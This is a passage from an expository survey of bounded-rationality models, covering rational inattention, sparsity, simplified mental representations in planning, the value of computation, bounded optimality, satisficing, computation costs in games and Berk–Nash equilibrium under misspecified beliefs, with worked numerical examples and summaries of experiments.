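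The modeller can describe these mistakes with the same model the agent uses, in which the agent's limited attention appears as a penalty. The agent has the right probabilities and payoffs, and when it is 73 per cent sure of an answer, it is right 73 per cent of the time.

An agent can choose as the formula describes without solving the maximisation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with too many options to inspect. The agent draws options at random, favouring those that past experience suggests are good, and stops at one that seems good enough. This is a randomised version of Simon's satisficing. Suppose the highest possible utility is 1 and the agent accepts an option of utility U with probability exp((U − 1)/λ). With λ = 1, the agent always accepts an option worth 1 and accepts an option worth 0 about 37 per cent of the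 time. If it is equally likely to draw either, and may draw a rejected option again, it chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time, as before.

### Options the agent never considers

If P(a) is zero, the agent never chooses act a, however high its payoff in the actual state. P(a) can be zero even if a is the best act in some states.

In the grower's original problem (6 for harvesting, 10 or 0 for waiting, and a 0.3 chance of a storm), a grower who learned nothing would wait. Compared with waiting, harvesting loses 4 in good weather and gains 6 in a storm, and it follows from Matějka and McKay's results that the grower never harvests if

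0.7·exp(−4/λ) + 0.3·exp(6/λ) ≤ 1.

This holds when λ is above about 11.5. The grower then waits without checking the forecast, even though harvesting is better three times in ten. At λ = 5, the grower looks into the weather a little and waits 87 per cent of the time when no storm is coming and 48 per cent of the time when one is.

Matějka and McKay give the example of a commuter who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. A fast bus is worth 1, a slow bus 0 and the train always 0.5. Each bus is as likely to be fast as slow. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that exactly one is fast, a 15 per cent chance that both are and a 15 per cent chance that neither is. At λ = 0.4 the commuter never takes the train, although it would be the best choice 15 per cent of the time. She uses all her attention to work out which bus is faster, because knowing that is more valuable than knowing whether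 both are slow. If the speeds of the two buses were independent, both would be slow a quarter of the time, and she would sometimes take the train.

She knows about the train and exactly how long it takes, but an observer who saw only her choices might conclude that she dislikes trains or does not know that one runs.

### Treating different situations alike

In the formula, the state affects the agent's choice only through the payoffs. If two states give every act the same payoff, the agent behaves the same way in both. A grower who would lose the crop to a storm from either the north or the west will make an effort to learn whether a storm is coming, but not from which direction. The agent has formed an abstraction, in the sense of the previous section, that nobody designed.

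States that call for different acts can also end up merged. In the two-state example at λ = 1, the agent finishes 73 per cent sure of one state or the other. If the first state has a prior probability of 0.6, the agent still ends up 73 per cent sure, but favours the first state more often. Once the prior reaches 0.73, it is already as strong as any belief worth paying for. The agent learns nothing and gives the same answer in both states. If a correct answer pays v, the agent merges the two states whenever

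(probability of the likelier state)/(probability of the other) ≥ exp(v/λ).

With a prior of 0.75 the ratio is 3, so at λ = 1 the agent merges the states when the prize is 1 and distinguishes them when it is 2. Unlike Abel and colleagues' agent in the previous section, which merged states with close values, a rationally inattentive agent may merge states with very different values if one of them is unlikely enough.

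In *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (2015), Tim Genewein, Daniel Braun and colleagues argued that an agent who can process only so much information does best to ignore distinctions that make little difference to its choices, and to ignore more of them as the limit tightens. There is some evidence that people do this. In *Attention constraints and learning in categories* (2023), Bhui and Jiao tracked what participants looked at in five preregistered experiments, and found that they concentrated on categories in a way consistent with economising on attention.

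Matějka and McKay show that the agent also merges options. If the commuter knows that the two buses always take equally long, she treats them as one, and adding the second does not make her less likely to take the train. This answers an objection that Gérard Debreu raised in 1960 to the ordinary logit formula. If a traveller takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, the formula implies that adding a second bus that differs only in colour reduces the train's share to a third. Debreu pointed out that it should not.

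### Experiments with red and blue balls

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested the theory on students, who looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have got every answer right, but very few did.

The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option A paid 50 points for certain, and each point gave a small chance of winning $20. Option B paid a little less than A with 49 red balls and a little more with 51, for example 40 and 55, so there was little reason to count. The researchers then added option C, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Counting was now worthwhile, because C was the best choice with 49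 red balls and B was the best with 51. When there were 51 red balls, the share choosing B rose from 28 to 56 per cent. Adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular if people always look equally hard and only their tastes vary. The experiment had just 28 participants, but the effect was large.

In the second experiment, 52 participants said whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for a reward of 5 to 95 points. Average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the lowest reward to 75 per cent at the highest. An agent with a fixed capacity, as in Sims's original version, would not have improved. But an agent whose utility falls by λ for each unit of mutual information, and who is right 67 per cent of the time for 5 points, should be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for 95. Averages can mislead here because λ varies from person to person, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's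 accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of the 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts, and in only 8 did it rise faster.

Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, likewise found people less responsive to incentives than this cost implies. A modeller should therefore not use a λ estimated at one level of reward to predict behaviour at a very different one.

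The data fit the prediction about priors somewhat better. In a third experiment, the probability of one state rose from 0.5 to as much as 0.85. Dean and Neligh used each participant's choices at even odds to work out when that person should stop learning and always give the likelier answer. As predicted, stopping was more common among those who should have stopped, but only around 30 per cent of them did so, compared with at most 13 per cent of those who should have kept learning.

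The fourth experiment bears on abstraction because the number of red balls varied more widely, over ranges as wide as 41 to 60, but the right answer depended only on whether there were more than 50. An agent with the mutual-information cost would be exactly as accurate with 51 red balls as with 60, since the payoffs are the same. The 23 participants' accuracy instead rose by about three percentage points with each additional ball away from an even split. People find similar-looking situations harder to tell apart, but the mutual-information cost does not depend on how similar they look.

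This undermines the claim that agents treat situations with equal payoffs identically, at least when they have to judge by eye. The earlier argument that acquiring two signals for the same act is wasteful still stands, because it holds for any information cost that rises with how informative the signals are.

Economists have proposed other costs in response. Caplin and Dean suggest keeping a cost on changes in belief but replacing entropy with a more flexible function. Another approach raises the mutual-information cost to a power. To allow for similarity, Hébert and Woodford assign states to overlapping neighbourhoods and make the cost of distinguishing two states depend on the neighbourhoods they share. A combination of neighbourhoods with one of the two more flexible costs fitted Dean and Neligh's data best, and in the 2023 published version of their paper they also favour a cost that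 allows for both problems.

A more flexible information cost weakens the theory's predictions, because nobody observes the cost directly. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that, for one given set of prior probabilities, a rationally inattentive agent with a suitable information cost can reproduce the choices of any of a broad class of models in which tastes vary at random. Dean and Neligh tested the predictions that remain when the cost may take any form. People must make sensible use of what they learn, and in the second experiment they must become no less accurate as the reward rises. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation for 81 per cent of participants, though they admit that the test was undemanding.

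Models with these costs all assume that the agent correctly chooses how much attention to pay, which is itself a hard problem. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues found that people would pay more to make a task less demanding when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their own attention correctly.

### Dropping what matters little

Xavier Gabaix took a different approach in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014). His agent considers many factors, responds too weakly to those that matter little, and ignores the least important ones altogether. (Shoppers who overlook a sales tax are a standard example of this kind of neglect.)

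Suppose the grower is deciding how long to irrigate. The ideal number of hours differs from the usual number because of soil moisture, temperature and wind, which vary independently. If the grower irrigates for a hours when a* would be ideal, the loss is ½(a − a*)². The grower gives each factor i an attention weight mᵢ between 0 and 1, and responds to it as if it had changed by only mᵢ times the true amount. Let Vᵢ be the variance in the ideal hours that comes from factor i, and let κ be the cost of full attention to one factor. The average loss from factor i plus the cost of attending to it is

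½(1 − mᵢ)²·Vᵢ + κ·mᵢ,

which is lowest at mᵢ = 1 − κ/Vᵢ, or at zero if that is negative. Say that soil moisture typically changes the ideal time by 2 hours, temperature by 1 hour and wind by 0.3 hours, so that the variances are 4, 1 and 0.09. With κ = 0.5 the weights are 0.875, 0.5 and 0. Soil that needs 2 more hours gets 1.75, heat that calls for 1 more hour gets half an hour, and the grower pays no attention to the wind.

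If attention is measured by mutual information, a rationally inattentive grower could learn about the ideal number of hours directly. That grower would respond too weakly to all three factors, including the wind, in the same proportion and with some random error. Gabaix's grower makes the same error whenever the same conditions recur. Gabaix's model is more plausible when information arrives one factor at a time, as it does from separate instruments.

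Gabaix's grower also acts on a false description of the situation, in which the wind never changes. To work out how much worse off this leaves the grower, the modeller needs a second description in which the wind changes.

### Which obstacles people represent

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested a related idea with mazes. Their cost for a simplified picture generalises the one in models like Gabaix's. Participants saw the whole maze from above and moved a dot to a goal around several obstacles. The researchers assumed that people plan in a simplified maze, or *construal*, that contains only some of the obstacles. The value of a construal c is

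U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan in the simplified maze, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the actual maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles included. Each move costs 1, so including an obstacle is worthwhile if leaving it out would cost more than one move. This formula uses two models, since the agent plans in the simplified maze and the modeller evaluates the plan in the full one.

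In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes containing seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle on an eight-point scale, later rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the model's probability that somebody would include an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, rated awareness was 0.13 higher on average. The result was similar when the obstacles disappeared after the first move, which forced people to plan in advance.

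An obstacle might be memorable just because it is close to the route. Ho and colleagues therefore designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important in choosing it. They showed 78 people two possible positions for an obstacle and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were, even after the researchers allowed for what two other groups remembered. One of these groups saw the same patterns without having to solve a maze, and the other followed a trail of markers along somebody else's route. In a further version, the obstacles were hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones they uncovered.

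Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other explanations, including distance from the route and several ways of searching through possible moves. On all nine measures, leaving out their model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to driving. In one example, a driver with limited attention represents only the two cars on the road.

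These experiments do not show how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues' program tried every subset of the obstacles, 128 for a maze with seven, and tested each resulting plan in the full maze. A person who could do that would not need to simplify. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that a person imagines a route with almost nothing in the way, follows it mentally, and adds an obstacle only when the route runs into it. In this account, the person then plans again from there and may forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

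Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, their model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the best version of Ho and colleagues' model. The two models predicted memory about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

To separate the two models, the researchers asked people to predict which of five bins a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles, and then tested their memory of the obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that made no difference to where it landed. It had only an even chance of hitting others, but those changed the result a great deal. People had better memory for the obstacles the ball was certain to hit. If they represented only what affects the outcome, they should have remembered the others better.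 The correlation with memory was 0.84 for Chen and colleagues' model and −0.65 for the value-based one.

This suggests that people remember an obstacle because they came across it while thinking, whether or not it turned out to matter. However, the evidence comes from a task in which people predicted a ball's path, while the value-based model was designed for planning. In both tasks the scene stayed still and in view, so people could easily look again. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places, such as their home town, to rely partly on simplifications they have already learned.

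In 40 randomly generated mazes, adding obstacles only on contact also led to simpler representations on average than choosing the best construal in advance, because a planner can ignore obstacles on routes it never considers. The researchers then scored each method by the length of the route, the number of obstacles represented and the amount of computation. Keeping every obstacle in mind scored best when the penalty was high for computation and low for representing obstacles. Choosing the best construal in advance scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for each obstacle represented.

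## Limited computation: what thinking costs

An agent can have every relevant fact and still not know what to do because it hasn't worked out what the facts imply, as in the prime-number bet. One way to model this is to let the agent choose how much time or effort to spend on a calculation that gives it a better idea of which act is best. A rationally inattentive agent chooses how much information to acquire in the same way.

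### The value of a further step

A program that plays a board game looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and it needs some way to choose which sequence to examine next and when to stop. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each step of the search by how much it could be expected to improve the program's move. In 1991 they defined the *value of computation*. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, this is the expected improvement in a decision from doing a computation and continuing optimally, less the cost of the computing. If the agent will take just one more step c and then act, the value is

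VOC(c) = E[maxₐ μ′(a)] − maxₐ μ(a) − cost(c),

where μ(a) is the agent's present estimate of what act a is worth and μ′(a) is the estimate it will have after the step. The agent does not yet know what μ′ will be, so it averages over the possible results.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which an option is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability, and finding out which reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. Suppose that the alternative is worth 1 for certain. Without thinking, the agent gets 1 on average whichever it picks. If it thinks, it takes the 1.75 half the time and the 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.375 before the 0.2 is subtracted. The value of the computation is 1.375 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.175, so the agent should think. If the certain option were worth only 0.5, thinking would raise the average from 1 to 1.125, a gain of less than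 0.2, so the agent should not think. Thinking is worthwhile only if the certain option is worth between 0.65 and 1.35, fairly close to the uncertain option's average of 1.

The other options also affect what the agent should think about first. Hay and colleagues add an option that is worth 1.5 or −1.5, again with equal probability, and finding out which reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the certain option is worth 0, the agent should examine the new option first, but if it is worth 1, the agent should start with the original uncertain option. The agent therefore cannot give each question a fixed priority.

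The one-step formula can mislead when thinking takes several steps, as it usually does. For example, a player might have to choose between move A, which wins half the time, and move B, which is equally likely to have a win rate of one-third or two-thirds. The player can imagine games that follow from B, each with B's true chance of ending in a win. Imagining each game is as bad for the player as losing half a percentage point from the chance of winning.

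Suppose the first imagined game is a win. The player now thinks that B has a 5/9 chance of winning and prefers it to A. One more game could not change this preference, since a loss would only make the two moves equal again. The one-step formula therefore gives another game a value of −0.005, and a player who follows it stops. But two losses in a row would make A the better move, and the chance of discovering this is worth the cost. The best rule is to keep imagining games until wins and losses differ by two. After subtracting the cost of thinking, this rule is worth a 53.2 per cent chance of winning, compared with 52.3 per cent for the one-step rule and 50 per cent for not thinking. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never recommends thinking when the agent should stop, but it often stops too early.

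The better rule takes 3.6 imagined games on average, with no upper limit. About one decision in 650 takes 18 games or more, which reduces the player's net payoff by at least 0.09. Knowing B's true quality at the start would have been worth only 0.083, so a player who thinks optimally will occasionally lose more by thinking than the decision was worth. Continuing is still optimal at each step because the player cannot undo the loss from earlier games and the next game is still worth imagining.

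### Deciding how long to think

Working out the rule for moves A and B takes more effort than imagining a few games. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is generally intractable, so designers use shortcuts. Russell and Wefald's program treated each step as if it were the last, an assumption they called untenable in general. It still soundly beat a standard search program at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions.

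A shortcut of this kind solves the designer's problem but not the theorist's. If thinking uses limited resources, then so does deciding how long to think, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. A modeller who assumes that the agent picks the best amount of thinking seems to reintroduce the unlimited rationality that the model was supposed to remove.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, accepts that adding another level does not help, since the agent would then need an optimal way of choosing a way of choosing. He instead continues the regress through all the finite levels and beyond, which yields a model of how the agent perceives all his options, including every way he might refine his perceptions. An agent in the prime bet might see that he can take the dollar, try a test, or look for a better test. Once the model includes every such possibility, Lipman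 argues, the agent must surely choose the one he perceives as best, so the modeller may consistently assume that he does.

This removes the inconsistency, but "best" now means best given the agent's perceptions. Suppose the agent believes every test takes hours, when one on his own computer takes a second. He takes the dollar, which is optimal in Lipman's sense. To predict this choice, the modeller has to know what the agent believes about his own thinking. The modeller also needs a description of how long the test really takes in order to say what the agent missed.

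### The best program for a machine

Russell took a different approach with Devika Subramanian in 1995. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask which program a given machine should run, instead of which act is best or how long to think about it. An agent has *bounded optimality* if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E. By definition, some program meets this standard. No chess program that runs on an ordinary computer can meet the older standard of always making the best possible move in time. A program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move, but as Russell and Subramanian remark, it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

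They illustrate the idea with a mail-sorting machine that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. The machine has three procedures for reading the address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce recommendations worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

A sorter that computed instantly would always follow the 7-second procedure's recommendation and earn 0.7. On the actual machine, that procedure alone earns only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because 70 per cent of the time the next letter arrives before it finishes. The 5-second procedure earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no combination of the three procedures does better. The bounded-optimal sorter therefore misses half its deadlines and misroutes letters that a slower procedure would have read correctly, but no other program for this machine would earn more.

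Bounded optimality also gives an answer to the regress. Before any mail arrived, the sorter's designer decided how long it would think, so the sorter does not have to make that decision. Learning can take the designer's place, and in animals evolution may have done so. Somebody or something still has to search for the program, but the effort of that search is spread over every decision the program makes.

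A search for the best program may not find it. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory has room for 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which is best. Evolution and learning may likewise settle on a program that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. A program can also stop being suitable when conditions change. If letters started arriving within 4 seconds of each other, the 5-second procedure would never finish, and the sorter would do better with the crude 2-second one.

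### Good enough

Simon did not think people needed to optimise even at this higher level. His satisficer searches for options one at a time and takes the first that meets an *aspiration level*, a standard of what is good enough. Aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

One of Simon's examples of search was the sale of a house. Suppose that one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anything from $200,000 to $300,000, and that each week on the market costs the seller $2,000. If r is the lowest acceptable offer in thousands of dollars, an offer beats r with probability (300 − r)/100, by (300 − r)/2 on average. The best r is the one at which another week is just worth its cost:

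(300 − r)²/200 = 2,

which gives r = 280. A seller who waits for $280,000 accepts $290,000 on average after five weeks, and nets $280,000. One who settles for $260,000 nets $275,000, and so does one who holds out for $290,000. Here a satisficer can be some way off the best aspiration level and lose little.

Simon acknowledged that if aspiration levels adapt to experience, they might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search. He cared more that a satisficer can act without knowing the range of offers or solving the equation for optimal search. An optimiser has to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation already too complicated to optimise.

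In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, Rubinstein (2021) argues that if agents in a model violate some standard of rationality, the model should specify how they reason, and the procedure should make sense and bear some relation to what we observe in real life. He calls a model without such a procedure "a bad model rather than a model of bounded rationality."

One of Rubinstein's examples, from work with Martin Osborne, is an election with candidates of the left, the centre and the right. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour the left, 40 per cent the right and 20 per cent the centre. In the usual game-theoretic analysis, voters work out what the others will do in the extremely unlikely event that a single vote decides the result. In Rubinstein's example, each voter instead asks two acquaintances how they intend to vote. If both name the same candidate, the voter thinks the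 race is decided and votes for their own favourite. If they name different candidates, the voter chooses whichever of those two they prefer.

A left-wing voter therefore switches to the centre only after meeting one supporter of the centre and one of the right. Let a be the share of left-wing voters who switch, which by symmetry is also the share on the right. The centre then has 0.2 + 0.8a of the vote and the right has 0.4(1 − a), so voting intentions are stable when

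a = 2(0.2 + 0.8a) × 0.4(1 − a).

The solution is a ≈ 0.24. The centre wins with 39 per cent, against 30.5 per cent for each of the others, although it is the first choice of only a fifth of the voters. This result comes from the sampling procedure, and a modeller could not have derived it by assuming only that voters "make mistakes".

### Is the procedure itself optimal?

Plausible procedures like this one are easy to invent. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed a way to choose among them. The modeller works out which of the procedures a mind could run makes the best use of its limited time and computing power, and hypothesises that people use that one. If people behave differently, the modeller revises the assumptions about what the mind can do and how much time and computing power it needs to do it.

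The best argument for this approach is that it lets a modeller predict when a procedure will change. For example, a modeller who derives a seller's minimum price of $280,000 from the cost of waiting, instead of only observing it, can work out that it will rise to $290,000 if the weekly cost falls to $500. The approach also explains why people use one rule of thumb and not another. Nobody has to solve the equation, because a habit that produces roughly the right choices is enough. Most people could acquire such a habit by trial and error, so the regress need not arise.

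Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested one prediction of the approach on more than 12 million games. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking in each position. They counted the benefit as high when a search 15 moves deep found a much better move than a search one move deep. Players spent longer on such positions, and the relationship was stronger among better players. A simple model that included the measured disadvantage of using up clock time reproduced the general pattern.

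This is good evidence that players think longer when thinking is more useful, on a task that people do for its own sake and practise a great deal. It does not show that they think for the best length of time, or how they decide when to stop. A player who slows down whenever the position looks complicated might produce the same pattern. Russek and colleagues regard that as compatible with their view, which concerns the results of the procedure, whereas Rubinstein thinks the model should contain the procedure itself. The disagreement matters in practice when conditions change. For example, a player with that habit would waste time on a position that looked complicated but had an obvious best move.

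Data on whole markets seldom settle such questions. Simon pointed out that many different decision rules, including some irrational ones, lead people to buy less of a good when its price rises, so this behaviour is not evidence that they maximise anything.

### Games in which players pay to compute

In games with several players, whether a solution exists can depend on how much utility the players lose by computing. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, in a model where each player chooses a program and loses utility by running it.

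In this version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Using a program that always makes the same move lowers a player's payoff by 1, and using one that randomises lowers it by 2. Against an opponent who plays the ordinary equilibrium, choosing each move a third of the time, every move does equally well on average, so always playing rock leaves a player 1 better off than randomising. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before these deductions and has the smaller deduction, so no equilibrium includes a player who randomises. If both players use fixed moves, one of them always wants to switch, because each move loses to another. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, with or without randomising.

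Halpern and Pass show that this happens whenever the three fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more. It can happen even when the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A program that tosses a coin a limited number of times can give a move a probability of 1/2 or 3/8, but never exactly 1/3, because the number of equally likely results is always a power of two. To get exactly 1/3, a program must sometimes keep tossing after the free steps run out.

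Such games can still have an approximate equilibrium. If randomising reduces a player's payoff by only 0.01 more than playing a fixed move does, two players who choose each move with equal probability are in an approximate equilibrium, since neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium exists in a broad class of these games if randomising does not reduce payoffs. There is some evidence that people find randomising difficult. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players switch between serving left and serving right too often for their choices to be random, even with large prizes at stake.

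Computing costs can also create an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. If they play a known number of rounds, the only ordinary equilibrium is to defect throughout. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both should defect in it. They should therefore also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. In experiments, however, people often cooperate.

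Suppose that both players use *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The only profitable change is to defect in the final round, for a gain of 2. But a program must count the rounds to defect only in the last one, and counting takes memory. If payoffs in each round are worth δ times as much as in the one before, the gain is worth 2δᴺ in a game of N rounds. With δ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, the gain is about 0.24, so reducing a player's payoff by 0.25 for the extra memory is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium.

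Counting to 20 may seem too easy to be a real difficulty for anyone, and a modeller who can choose the costs of computation freely can explain almost anything. Halpern and Pass themselves note that practically any strategies are an equilibrium under some set of costs. They suggest testing the explanation by showing the players how many rounds remain. If people then defect more at the end, counting probably took them some effort.

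### Experiments with hard problems

Computer scientists can say how hard some problems are, so researchers can test whether people find the same problems hard. In the *knapsack problem*, a person has to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is within a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and the items are a 6-kilogram one worth $9 and two 5-kilogram ones worth $7 each. Someone who starts with the item worth the most per kilogram gets $9 and has no room for another, while the other two together are worth $14. Each additional item doubles the number of possible sets, so there are 1,024 sets with ten items and about a million with twenty.

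Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave people such problems in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016). People did worse on the problems that are harder for a computer, and only a minority found the best set. Those who found it often did so quickly but apparently did not realise they had. Participants also kept working long after further effort had stopped improving their answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop when the value of computation falls to zero. It is not surprising that people misjudge when to stop, though, because confirming that no better set exists may take as much work as finding the best one.

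Complexity may also explain behaviour that economists have attributed to people's attitudes to risk. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning a prize and undervalue large chances. Ryan Oprea, in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), compared lotteries with payments that involved no risk but looked just as complicated. For example, if 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, a lottery pays whatever is in one box drawn at random, while its riskless "mirror" pays the average of all the boxes, $2.50, for certain. Oprea found that people misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, often by as much, and that people who misvalued the lotteries more tended to misvalue the mirrors more too.

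The two explanations call for different models. If somebody pays $4 for the lottery, a modeller can attribute that to a taste for long shots and use the same description of the lottery as the buyer. If the same person pays $4 for the mirror, a taste for risk can't explain it. The modeller then needs two descriptions of the mirror, one in which it is worth $2.50 and another in which the buyer thinks it is worth more.

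Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues objected that many of Oprea's participants had misunderstood the instructions and may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. They argued that participants who made no errors on the comprehension questions treated the two differently. If so, the original result is weaker evidence about complexity than it seemed. But people who make such errors are probably also more likely to find the calculation hard, so excluding them may remove some of the people whom complexity affects.

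## Agents who reason correctly from a wrong model

An agent can have all the data, make no errors of calculation, and still be wrong, because the truth was never among the possibilities she considered. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster is sure that the chance of rain is either 30 per cent or 90 per cent. She keeps perfect records and applies Bayes' rule. After a month with 15 wet days and 15 dry ones, the odds in favour of 30 per cent have risen by a factor of

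(0.3 × 0.7)¹⁵ / (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁵,

which is about 330,000. She is now almost certain of something false, and more data of the same kind will only make her more certain.

The agent's model is a set of *candidates*, each of which gives a probability to everything that might happen. She uses data to choose among them. Her model is *misspecified*, meaning that the set excludes the true process, so no amount of data can lead her to it.

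Like Laskey's forecaster when every available model was wrong, such an agent settles on the candidates with the highest average log probability, as the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966. These are the candidates with the lowest *relative entropy*. If P(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and P_θ(y) the probability according to candidate θ, the relative entropy of θ is

Σ_y P(y)·ln[P(y)/P_θ(y)],

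also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the candidate is exactly right, and otherwise it measures how much evidence builds up against the candidate, on average, with each observation. For the forecaster it is 0.09 for the 30 per cent candidate and 0.51 for the 90 per cent one.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

An agent's beliefs can affect the data it learns from. A shop that never cuts its price, for example, never finds out how much it would sell at a lower one, whereas a forecaster's beliefs do not affect the weather. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a solution for agents like the shop.

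The *objective game* is the modeller's model, which includes what each player observes. Each player's *subjective model* is a set of possible accounts of how that player's actions lead to consequences. A player need not know that other players exist.

For a single agent who receives no information before acting, let σ(x) be the probability of choosing act x. The fit of candidate θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σ_y P(y|x)·ln[P(y|x)/P_θ(y|x)].

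This is relative entropy again, averaged over the acts the agent takes. A candidate's mistakes about an act count in proportion to how often the agent chooses that act, so mistakes about an act the agent never chooses do not count.

The strategy σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if the agent has some belief about the candidates that makes every act she uses optimal and gives positive probability only to candidates that minimise K(σ, θ). With several players, both conditions apply to each of them. Nash equilibrium has the same condition on acts but requires beliefs to be correct, whereas here they need only fit as well as the player's model allows. The acts determine the data, the data determine which candidate fits best, and that candidate determines the acts, so an equilibrium is a point at which all three are consistent.

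### A firm that misjudges demand

Esponda and Pouzo consider a monopolist with no costs who can charge a price of 2 or 10. Sales vary randomly around an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The firm correctly believes that average sales equal a − b × price, but it also believes that a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. These ranges exclude the true values, a = 42 and b = 4.

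Neither always charging 2 nor always charging 10 is an equilibrium. If the firm always charges 2, it sells 34 units on average, and the only candidate that fits is a = 40 and b = 3. Under that candidate, the firm would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so it would raise its price. If the firm always charges 10, it sells 2 units on average. Every candidate that fits implies sales of at least 26 units at a price of 2, so the firm would cut its price.

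In the only equilibrium, the firm charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one, and it believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3.

| Price | True average sales | True revenue | Sales the firm expects | Revenue the firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 6.7 | 66.7 |

The firm thinks the two prices are equally good, although one earns more than three times as much as the other. No candidate fits both prices, so the best one fits the usual price closely and the rare high price, 10, badly. If the firm charged 10 more often, those periods would count for more and it would learn to avoid that price, while charging 10 less often would make it start to look attractive again.

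The firm would not discover the error from its total revenue, because true average revenue is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, or 66.7, exactly what the firm expects. Comparing sales at each price would reveal the error, but only to someone willing to consider values of a above 40.

The firm could behave this way without tossing a coin, by charging 2 for long stretches and occasionally trying 10. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players who learn by Bayes' rule settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium (strictly, of a game with slightly randomised payoffs). But they may never settle. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, consider an employee who learns about the results of his actions and looks only one period ahead. If he has two possible actions, the share of time he spends on each converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium,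 barring coincidences in how well the candidate models fit, but with three or more actions it may not converge.

### When the truth is among the candidates

Esponda and Pouzo prove that Berk–Nash equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium if each player's candidate models include the truth, whatever the other players do, and the data leave only one possible prediction for every act. Molavi's *Macroeconomics with Learning and Misspecification* (2019) extends the idea to whole economies, where the corresponding special case is rational expectations. A modeller who gives agents the true model therefore assumes both that they have considered the truth and that they could distinguish it from the alternatives by experience.

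The second assumption can fail on its own. Suppose the firm considers any a from 5 to 45 and any b from 0.5 to 4.5, ranges that include the true values. It has always charged 10 and believes that a = 7 and b = 0.5. It expects to sell 2 units and does, for a revenue of 20. It expects to sell only 6 units at the low price, for a revenue of 12, so it never cuts its price and never discovers that it would sell 34.

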